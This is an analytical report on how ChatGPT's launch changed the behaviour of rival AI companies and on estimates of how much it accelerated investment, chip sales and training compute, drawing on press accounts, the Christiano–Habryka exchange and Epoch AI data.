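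The leading laboratories were competing but did not publish as fast as they could. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months out of concern about AGI, even though it worried that a rival would publish first. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, and Cottier thinks it could have published nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have delayed partly because they didn't want others to have such powerful models too soon.

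### The chatbots Google held back

Google was even more cautious with chatbots. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, its researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific. The two percentages averaged 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Training Meena took about a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, so Google was already training models on a similar scale. Google declined to offer even a research demonstration, citing safety and bias.

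Its successor, LaMDA, had up to 137 billion parameters. Google presented it in May 2021 with sample conversations in which it played the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane, but did not let the public use it. The company said it first wanted to check LaMDA for fairness, accuracy and safety. The chatbot became famous in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that it was sentient. That August, Google began letting a limited number of people try it in a few narrow exercises.

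Google gave these reasons before ChatGPT existed, so it did not invent them to excuse falling behind. They may still have been incomplete, because a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for search advertising, which made Google most of its money. In December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because a mistake would do more harm to its reputation. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Its service opened to the public in September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

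### Anthropic

OpenAI also lost staff to Anthropic, which its former vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela founded in 2021 with several colleagues, including Kaplan and Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author. The founders thought that developers needed to do more to make models safe. They also expected models to keep improving as they got larger, and they did not need a public demonstration to persuade them because they had produced the evidence themselves.

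Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, and another $580 million in April 2022. Its founders had left OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a safer alternative to Google. People who feared what others might do with powerful AI had founded both companies to build it themselves.

Anthropic later said that it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. So at least two of OpenAI's rivals had working chatbots before ChatGPT came out but had chosen not to release them widely. If ChatGPT sped them up, it did so mainly by changing their minds about when to release.

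## November 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and how rival firms responded

OpenAI also had an unreleased chatbot, and nearly abandoned it. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that a team began building it in early 2022 because conversation seemed a good way to teach GPT-3 to do what its users wanted. The first outside testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the data. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the public release as almost a last resort and admitted he had not known whether it would work.

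### Why OpenAI released it when it did

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it early in 2023, together with chatbots through which people could try it. In mid-November, managers gave staff about two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older, weaker model. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported in February 2023 that executives feared a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. In November 2023, The Atlantic reported, citing three people who were at the company, that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic.

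Anthropic had a chatbot but had chosen not to release it. If these reports are right, OpenAI hurried because it expected a launch that Anthropic was not planning, and Anthropic then released its chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. This resembles Merton's example of two nations, each arming because it expects the other to attack.

The evidence that fear of a rival prompted ChatGPT's release comes from anonymous employees. OpenAI said publicly that it wanted to learn from users' feedback. It also had a financial motive, because it expected costs of about $545 million and revenue of less than $30 million in 2022, and was raising money at the time. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. Feedback and fundraising were good reasons to release a chatbot at some point, but only the fear of a rival explains why OpenAI didn't wait a few months for GPT-4.

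OpenAI's staff seem not to have expected ChatGPT to be so popular. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic's account of a betting pool among employees on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". Competitors are unlikely to have prepared for a success that surprised OpenAI itself, so the changes they made in the following weeks were probably reactions to the launch.

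### What was new about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch announcement that ChatGPT was a version of a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022, months before the launch. The company had adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which it had already used on an earlier model, InstructGPT.

First, people wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Then the model produced several replies to the same message, and people ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. In the usual form of the method, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

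P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

so a reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Finally, the chatbot practised writing replies, and the training program adjusted it to earn higher scores.

OpenAI illustrated the result with a trick question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's reply described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT's pointed out that he had died in 1506. The method also often made ChatGPT wordy, because the people who ranked the replies tended to prefer longer ones.

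It is hard to tell how much of ChatGPT's success came from this training and how much from its free public website. Programmers had been able to pay for GPT-3.5 models for months without any public excitement, but those models had less of the new training. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, davinci-002 had learned from human demonstrations and highly rated samples, and only its successor, davinci-003, used full reinforcement learning. OpenAI released davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT, which left no time to see whether it would have become popular without the website.

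Two earlier free chatbots offer a rough comparison, since neither caused an emergency at Google. Character.AI opened to the public in September, and Meta put Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, online on 15 November but withdrew it after three days because it generated convincing nonsense. A free website was therefore not enough by itself to alarm Google, and ChatGPT's effect probably also depended on answers good enough to bring people back.

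### Google

Most of the firms that responded had related work under way before the launch.

| Company | Before 30 November 2022 | First release afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Testing a chatbot, "Sydney", in its search engine Bing | New Bing, 7 February 2023, with a waiting list |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3 and Galactica | LLaMA, 24 February 2023, for researchers |
| Anthropic | Claude, unreleased | Claude, 14 March 2023 |
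| Baidu | ERNIE language models | Ernie Bot, 16 March 2023, by invitation |
| Google | LaMDA, in limited public tests | Bard, 21 March 2023, in the United States and Britain |
| xAI | Did not exist | Grok, November 2023, for a limited group |

Google had the most to lose, because search brought in about 60% of its revenue. In December 2022, newspapers reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the company's agenda changed within nine days. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, ordered a set of AI products to be prepared immediately. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, told four employees to spend the weekend rewriting a product safety presentation for the executives who reviewed new technology. Walker now had to persuade those executives to set aside their usual caution.

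The best evidence is an internal Google presentation, which Kahn describes from an earlier newspaper report. Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, introduce 20 new AI products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot. Some of those products must already have been in development, since Google could hardly have created all 20 in three weeks. But Google was now willing to release them, reversing the reasoning that had kept Meena and LaMDA from the public. It made this change before any user had left for a rival.

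Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and on 8 February shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 8%, while the American market lost about 1%. Investors evidently cared whether Google could compete, though either Bard's mistake or a strong showing by Bing could explain the fall.

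Pichai later described a calmer reaction. In March 2023 he told a New York Times podcast that he had not issued a code red himself, though others at Google may have used the phrase. In October 2025 he said ChatGPT had excited him because it showed the public was ready. He thought that if ChatGPT had not come first, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot some months later, once it had fewer faults. If so, ChatGPT's launch brought Bard forward by only months.

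Pichai's claim that Google had been about to act anyway is hard to believe fully. Google had kept Meena and its successor from general release for almost three years, and Jeff Dean was still urging caution in December 2022. Pichai also has a reason to make the claim. In December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had invested too little after inventing the transformer and had been afraid to release chatbots because they say foolish things. Without ChatGPT, Google might well have waited another year, or until another company moved first.

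On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. The two had worked separately since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and had competed for computing power and credit. Pichai said that combining them would speed up Google's progress. Their first large joint project was Gemini, a family of models that Google released in December 2023. Google had tolerated the duplication for nine years and ended it within five months of ChatGPT's launch, although rising training costs might eventually have forced a merger anyway.

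In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot that, like ChatGPT, used human feedback. In January 2023 Hassabis said the company might offer Sparrow to a limited group of testers that year. But he told The Guardian in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer and researchers would have done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The pressure he described affected the direction of research as well as its speed, because people and chips that might have gone to science went to assistants.

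### Microsoft

Microsoft was already negotiating its $10 billion investment in OpenAI when ChatGPT came out, although Quartz lists the investment among ChatGPT's results. The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 October 2022, almost six weeks before the launch, that the two companies were in advanced talks. OpenAI also needed the money regardless of how the public received ChatGPT. The new deal brought Microsoft's total investment to $13 billion, including $1 billion from 2019 and another $2 billion that nobody had disclosed at the time.

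ChatGPT may have improved OpenAI's terms with Microsoft, but nobody outside the talks can measure this effect. Kahn reports that after the earliest investors had recovered their money, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion. Gordon (2023) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who called the proposed investment a "smart poker play". The $13 billion was a cautious investment for a company of Microsoft's size, at about 15% of one year's pre-tax profit.

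Bing's chatbot was older than ChatGPT too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tried GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and has said that its translation of a Persian poem persuaded him of its power. On 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's release, somebody complained on a Microsoft help forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was being rude, so Microsoft was already testing one on real users. Microsoft might have launched the chatbot in February 2023 anyway, but ChatGPT's success guaranteed it an audience and gave Microsoft more to lose by waiting.

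Nadella openly wanted Google to compete. On the day of the Bing launch, he told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and that people should know Microsoft had made it do so. He had little to lose because Bing had about 3% of the search market, compared with more than 90% for Google, and even a small gain would have been worth a great deal. A year later Bing's share had barely changed, so the loss of search share that Google feared had mostly not happened, although Google had already responded to the threat.

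Over the following months Microsoft added OpenAI's models to its Office software, as MIT Technology Review had reported in February that it would. Microsoft had used OpenAI's models in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, since 2021. ChatGPT probably expanded and sped up this existing effort.

### Meta and Anthropic

Meta had built large models for years, and its first reaction to ChatGPT was mixed. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative as science. A month later Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, pictures or other material. Meta says it trained LLaMA, its language model, between December 2022 and February 2023. A project of that size needs months of preparation, so ChatGPT can't have prompted it.

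Meta could move quickly into chatbots partly because it had already ordered graphics chips to compete with TikTok. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that the company had ordered large numbers of them in 2022 to recommend short videos, because TikTok had shown how far behind Meta was. He said he had doubled the order in case something else came up.

Meta meant to share LLaMA only with approved researchers, but someone leaked it online within about a week, and programmers began to build on it. In May 2023, a Google researcher wrote in an internal document quoted by Quartz that "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", since outsiders could copy and improve such models cheaply. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for commercial use. This widened the competition beyond the firms that could afford to train a large model from scratch.

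Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that changed its decision. It held Claude back in 2022, then released it on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, praised the earlier delay in a paper she co-wrote that October. She argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic had avoided adding to the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Altman quarrelled with her over the paper before the board briefly removed him in November 2023.

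Dario Amodei told Time in 2024 that he suspected Anthropic had been right to hold back Claude, though he did not think it was clear-cut. The delay probably lost Anthropic a great deal of business. It did not give the world much extra time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year after Anthropic had finished training Claude. The episode also shows that firms could resist a race when they believed they would be starting it, but found this much harder once another firm had started it. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* makes a similar but more cautious judgement, that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

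### xAI and the Chinese firms

Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023, a few weeks after reports that he was recruiting researchers for a rival to ChatGPT. That same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced the company in July. xAI is the strongest case of a company founded because of ChatGPT, since Musk had been away from OpenAI for five years and hadn't started a competitor. But Musk already feared that others would control AGI, as he had in 2015, so ChatGPT's launch revived an old motive by showing him that OpenAI was winning.

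Baidu announced Ernie Bot on 7 February 2023, the day of Microsoft's Bing event. When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented it on 16 March, he admitted it was far from perfect and said the company was introducing it because the market demanded it. His statement is unusually direct evidence that Baidu rushed. Alibaba followed with its own chatbot in April. Both companies had been training large models since at least 2021, so ChatGPT influenced how they used these models more than whether they built them.

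The first Chinese response to ChatGPT was commercial rather than state-led, and some of it came from people outside the large firms. In February, Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, offered $50 million of his own money to start what he called China's OpenAI. The government required firms to get approval before offering chatbots to the general public, and Ernie Bot did not open to everyone until the end of August. Gordon noted in January that Beijing was reportedly pausing investments and subsidies for its chip industry. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales both before and after ChatGPT's release.

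### How much time the launch saved

Few people have tried to quantify these effects. The most careful attempt is an exchange that began on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the launch, when Paul Christiano published a defence of the early research on RLHF. Christiano had helped develop the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he thought it would help make AI safe. He argued that it mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway.

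Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where the essay appeared, disagreed. He guessed that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, with an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He attributed most of this to RLHF. He believed that only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, had a working version of the method. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on applying the method to language models, had moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. This partly supports Habryka's point that the knowledge spread from one group.

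Christiano replied that ChatGPT had a large effect because people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought something would have made them notice anyway, probably GPT-4 if not ChatGPT. He found it reasonable to call the release a really destructive decision by OpenAI, but unreasonable to count $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have gone into AI. He said people should instead ask how much investment the launch brought forward, and by how long.

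Habryka then explained his figure, starting from a broad estimate of $200 billion to $500 billion for total AI investment in 2023, including large companies' internal spending. He supposed that investment might easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That attributed $50 billion to $125 billion to products, of which ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20%. Christiano had at first complained that such attributions would add up to far more than the total variation. He later pointed out that because variances are what add up, the individual effects can sum to more than the total variation. If total investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

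Once he saw how large a total Habryka had in mind, Christiano said he was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka answered that the extra money would go more directly to AGI than most AI investment, so he gave it three to five times the weight. He also saw a small chance of a much larger effect on the race, and his overall estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

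The timing formula from the first part of the report, Δ = ln(1+x)/ln(g), allows a check on both.

| Increase from ChatGPT | Size | Time saved if investment doubles yearly | If it quadruples yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion out of $500 billion | 2% | 1.5 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| $10 billion out of $200 billion | 5% | 3.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| The same, counted 3 times, out of $500 billion | 6% | 4.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
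| The same, counted 5 times, out of $200 billion | 25% | 17 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| $10 billion out of $50 billion | 20% | 14 weeks | 6.9 weeks |

Christiano's arithmetic is correct. One or two weeks corresponds to investment that roughly triples every year, and one to four weeks covers both of his cases at slower growth. Habryka's range also fits his assumptions, but if a dollar aimed at AGI counts five times, the dollars that OpenAI, DeepMind and others were already aiming at it should count five times too. That raises the total and makes the increase smaller relative to it.

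The last row comes from a commenter who doubted that the large technology companies could usefully spend close to $50 billion each on AI in a year. At typical salaries and equipment costs, that would mean about 55,000 people per company. He thought $50 billion for all of them together was more likely. With that total, the same $10 billion saves more than three months without any special weighting. The two sides therefore disagreed more about which other spending to compare ChatGPT with than about ChatGPT itself. The narrower total is more relevant to estimating when AGI arrives, because much of the broad total went to applications that would never have produced a more general model.

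Both men also had a stake in the answer. Christiano was defending years of his own work, and Habryka had long argued that people who worried about AI were helping to speed it up. But each conceded good points the other made, and both wrote down their assumptions before the outcome was known.

### What later events have tested

Christiano was right about when GPT-4 would come out. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and had planned to offer it through chatbots before anyone knew that ChatGPT would succeed. Without ChatGPT, the same schedule would have introduced the public to modern chatbots about three and a half months later. But ChatGPT had already built an audience for GPT-4. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading this. GPT-4 on its own might have spread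 more slowly, especially since OpenAI charged for it.

Delaying public attention by three and a half months would not necessarily delay AGI by as long. Holden Karnofsky, who has funded and written about AI safety, made this argument in another exchange in mid-2023. His opponent had claimed that competition from Anthropic had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early, and had shortened the time to powerful AI by three to five months. Karnofsky replied that research would have continued while ChatGPT remained unreleased, and that the firms already in the field had enough money to work at nearly full speed. Investment would also depend partly on what the models could do and earn, which a later launch would not have changed. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he was not a neutral judge of that company, but his argument doesn't depend on any judgment of Anthropic.

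His claim about speed fits OpenAI better than Google. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before ChatGPT launched. Google also had plenty of money, but it still had two rival laboratories and a policy of caution, both of which it changed after the launch. Its organisation and unwillingness had held it back, and an estimate based only on dollars leaves these out.

Christiano's belief that simpler methods could replace RLHF got some support in March 2023, when Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 sample instructions and answers, without using human feedback of their own. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 and behaved much like OpenAI's davinci-003 in a small comparison. But the samples came from davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Alpaca therefore shows how easily others could copy RLHF's results, but is weaker evidence of whether they would have achieved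 them without it.

Habryka worried most about the number of competitors, and events since then support his concern. xAI, Mistral in France, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China all started in 2023. Some of their founders would have entered the field anyway. DeepSeek's parent, a Chinese investment fund, had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before ChatGPT existed. But Christiano had also suggested that more people entering the field might matter more than the weeks saved. A model that treats the launch as a single addition to spending leaves out the new firms' continued investment and the competitive responses they provoke from each other.

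The estimates also assume that spending kept growing at its old rate after ChatGPT. OpenAI told investors to expect $200 million of revenue in 2023, but by the end of that year it was reportedly earning at an annual rate of $1.6 billion. If the success of chatbots also made investment grow faster, the time saved would increase every year, and an estimate of one to four weeks would be too low even if Christiano was right about the first $10 billion.

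## Investment, chips and training compute before and after ChatGPT

Several long-running data series can be used to check whether growth kept its old rate after ChatGPT's launch, as Christiano and Habryka assumed. Most come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power, hardware and money goes into AI. After November 2022, training compute stayed close to its old trend, but chip sales doubled and doubled again within a year, and private investment in AI companies fell.

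### Training compute

Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. Models count as notable if, for example, they are widely used or their paper has more than a thousand citations. In 2022, Epoch AI had estimated annual growth at a factor of about 4, using data that ended nine months before ChatGPT's release. That estimate provides a pre-ChatGPT trend for comparison.

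To look for a break, Epoch AI fitted four curves. The simplest is steady growth, a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The others allow a change in the growth rate, a sudden jump, or growth that keeps getting faster. Flexible curves tend to fit better even when nothing has changed, so Epoch AI compared the four with a score that penalises flexibility, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

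Here k is the number of quantities the analyst can adjust, n is the number of models in the data, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the best version of the curve fits the data. A lower score is better. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on a few models.

| Curve | BIC, all notable models | Resamples in which it beat steady growth |
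| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady growth | 1,351.9 | |
| Growth that keeps getting faster | 1,354.5 | 24% |
| One change in the growth rate | 1,358.1 | 42% |
| One jump | 1,361.3 | 46% |

The steady-growth model scores best, but the other models beat it often enough that Epoch AI does not rule out an acceleration. The date of any break is also uncertain. The best estimate for a jump is December 2018, but estimates from resampled data range from April 2013 to October 2023.

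The same analysis gives only weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. For language models alone, steady growth again scores better than growth with a jump, at 682.7 against 694.8. The best-fitting date for a jump is November 2022, the month of the launch, and the curve then grows 71-fold a year, but the 90% interval for that rate runs from 3.9 to 9,773. That date is also too early for ChatGPT to have caused the jump, because developers had already done most or all of the training for any large model released in the weeks after the launch.

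A simpler check starts from the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations it took to train GPT-3 and multiplies that figure by 4 or 5 for each year after the model's release in May 2020. Epoch AI did this calculation for GPT-4 and for Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models. The last row of the table extends it to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Line at 4 times a year | Line at 5 times a year |
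| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 11 × 10^26 |

All three models fall between the two lines. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT could not have influenced its training compute, but GPT-4 is a useful dividing point. Training compute grew about 4.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Growth at the frontier therefore did not speed up and may have slowed slightly.

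This test could easily miss a real effect. Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4 times a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. If the launch had doubled the growth factor from 4.1 to 8.2, the new factor would still lie inside that interval. The line from GPT-3 also looks more reliable in hindsight than it would have at the time. A forecaster in mid-2020, with only the earlier data, would have found growth of about 3 times a year for notable models and 7 times a year for the largest. Those rates would have put the largest model of March 2023 anywhere between 0.6 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 operations.

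The effect may also have needed more time to appear. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses data on more than 500 machines, attributes the growth of training compute mainly to larger AI supercomputers. The biggest now have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, companies need about two years to build the largest data centres, so Google probably trained Gemini Ultra in buildings it had planned before ChatGPT came out. This may be why Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that the training compute of Google's models had departed from the company's own trend of growing about fivefold a year, even though Google had by then merged its laboratories and become less cautious.

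Without ChatGPT, the old trend might not have continued. The cost of training the largest models grows about 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold in three years, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI already expected to spend far more than it earned in 2022, and by 2025 it was spending about $16 billion a year on cloud computing alone, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI would have found it very hard to raise that much without a popular product. Google could have paid from its own profits, but it had been slower to build on its research. xAI, which trained Grok 4, might not exist without ChatGPT.

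### AlphaGo in the same data

The compute data are also the longest series that might show AlphaGo's influence, but two versions of AlphaGo distort them. AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, both date from 2017 and used far more compute than any other system of the time. Most of that compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

With both included, the training compute of the largest models appears to grow very fast until about the start of 2018, then by a factor of only 3.3 a year. Without them, growth still slows, but to a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers had at first used far less computing power than was available, and that once they caught up, further growth required large dedicated clusters and better chips. With or without the two models, growth in training compute did not speed up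 after AlphaGo's matches. This is consistent with the South Korean and Chinese programmes, which mostly funded things other than training compute.

### Chips

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its hardware research, includes an October 2026 finding by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You on the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. According to Epoch AI, this total grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The unit is one H100, the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that a chip's value in this unit is the number of simple operations it can do per second divided by the number an H100 can do.

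Suppose that without the launch sales would have grown 2.5 times in 2023, as they did later. By the end of the year they would then have been 6/2.5, or 2.4, times lower than they were. By the formula for timing effects, the surge put them ahead by

Δ = ln(2.4) / ln(2.5) = 0.96 years

or about eleven months. The lead seems to have lasted. If buyers had only brought forward their orders for 2024, growth in that year would have fallen well below 2.5 times, and it did not. There are some signs of slower growth since then, but Epoch AI calls them statistically insignificant and notes that they may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

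The result depends heavily on the assumption that growth in 2023 was 2.5 times. If it was 4 times, the lead shrinks to about five months, and if it was 2 times, the lead rises to about fourteen. The 2.5 figure also comes from the years after ChatGPT's launch, when ChatGPT may itself have affected growth. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all installed Nvidia chips has grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, which gives the assumption some support. But that average includes the surge, so growth before 2023 was probably lower.

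The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly estimates to show when the change came. It totals Nvidia's main AI chips, including the versions made for China.

| Quarter | Chips sold | Computing power, in H100s | Estimated spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 | $2.7 billion |
| July to September 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | $2.7 billion |
| October to December 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | $2.5 billion |
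| January to March 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 | $2.7 billion |
| April to June 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 | $5.8 billion |
| July to September 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | $9.2 billion |
| October to December 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | $11.4 billion |

Spending was flat for a year and then more than doubled in one quarter, the sharpest break in any series in this history. The exact quarter is less certain than it appears in the table, because Nvidia's financial quarters end a month after the calendar ones and Epoch AI interpolated between them, as its *Methodology* describes. Nvidia also doesn't publish sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI estimated these from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices.

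The main rival explanation for the surge in computing power is the H100 chip, but most of the surge came from higher spending. Nvidia was shipping the H100 by October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, and each one had about three times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100. Computing power would therefore have surged in 2023 even if spending had stayed the same. In the table, computing power grew 5.8-fold between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023 and spending grew 4.6-fold, so the computing power that a dollar bought rose only 1.3-fold. The gain per dollar was smaller than the gain per chip because the H100 cost about twice as much as the A100.

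The H100 could still have attracted that money. Sales of the A100 roughly halved in late 2022, which suggests that some customers were waiting for the new chip, and their delayed orders would make growth in 2023 look larger. Google's spending on TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, is a partial check, because the arrival of the H100 gave Google no reason to buy more of them. Epoch AI estimates that this spending tripled between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, and that the computing power Google bought grew almost fivefold. Google had new chips of its own in that period, and the early TPU estimates are rough. But spending on both companies' chips rose together, which is easier to explain by demand for AI than by the merits of the H100.

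Some of the demand for AI may have had causes other than ChatGPT. Spending doubled in the quarter that began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI attributes the surge to both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Chips take months to make, so buyers probably placed some of those orders before GPT-4 came out. But if Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have gotten investors' attention anyway, most of the surge would have happened a few months later without ChatGPT. The eleven months would then be the effect of chatbots in general, and only three or four of them would be due to the decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022.

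A chip shortage and a US export ban also affected sales. There was reportedly a widespread shortage of H100s in 2023, so the figures reflect how fast Nvidia could deliver, and demand may have risen earlier and further than sales did. In October 2023 the United States banned the sale of the chip versions Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese firms accounted for about a fifth of spending in the quarter before the ban, and may have bought early because they expected it.

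### Private investment and capital expenditure

The financial figures give a much less clear answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a database of private funding, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The table shows the report's totals alongside capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The capital expenditure figures up to 2023 are approximate cash purchases of property and equipment, taken from the companies' own accounts. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which also counts equipment acquired through finance leases. The 2026 figure comes from Goldman's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026).

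| Year | Private investment in AI companies | Capital expenditure of the four firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $58 billion | $70 billion |
| 2020 | $74 billion | $95 billion |
| 2021 | $145 billion | $130 billion |
| 2022 | $113 billion | $150 billion |
| 2023 | $104 billion | $145 billion |
| 2024 | $151 billion | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $345 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | | possibly over $700 billion |

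Private investment fell by 8% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Central banks had raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and venture capital was shrinking almost everywhere, so the fall might have been much larger without ChatGPT.

The 2021 peak in private investment makes any extrapolation unreliable, because the 2025 figure is above the trend if 2021 is left out and below it if 2021 is included. Investment was $43 billion in 2018. If it had kept growing at its 2018–2020 rate, it would have reached about $283 billion in 2025, and the real figure is 22% higher. At the 2018–2021 rate, it would have reached about $736 billion, and the real figure is less than half of that.

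Generative AI companies received $171 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. Investment in all other AI companies rose by no more than 84%. ChatGPT and its successors probably contributed to the difference. But a few very large deals dominate these figures. In 2025, 28 deals were worth more than $1 billion each, and the $40 billion that OpenAI raised equals about a fifth of that year's increase in total AI investment. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) cites an estimate that very large deals account for about 73% of global AI investment by value. These totals therefore reflect the decisions of a small number of investors, most of whom could have judged OpenAI's models without seeing a public chatbot.

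Investors in Paris could try ChatGPT as easily as investors in San Francisco, but in 2025 private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States and only 7% in Europe, according to Stanford HAI. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* finds that AI venture capital in the European Union has not risen above its 2021 level. Seeing the demonstration was therefore not enough to persuade investors to commit large sums. They also needed nearby companies that could plausibly build something similar, and nearly all of those were American.

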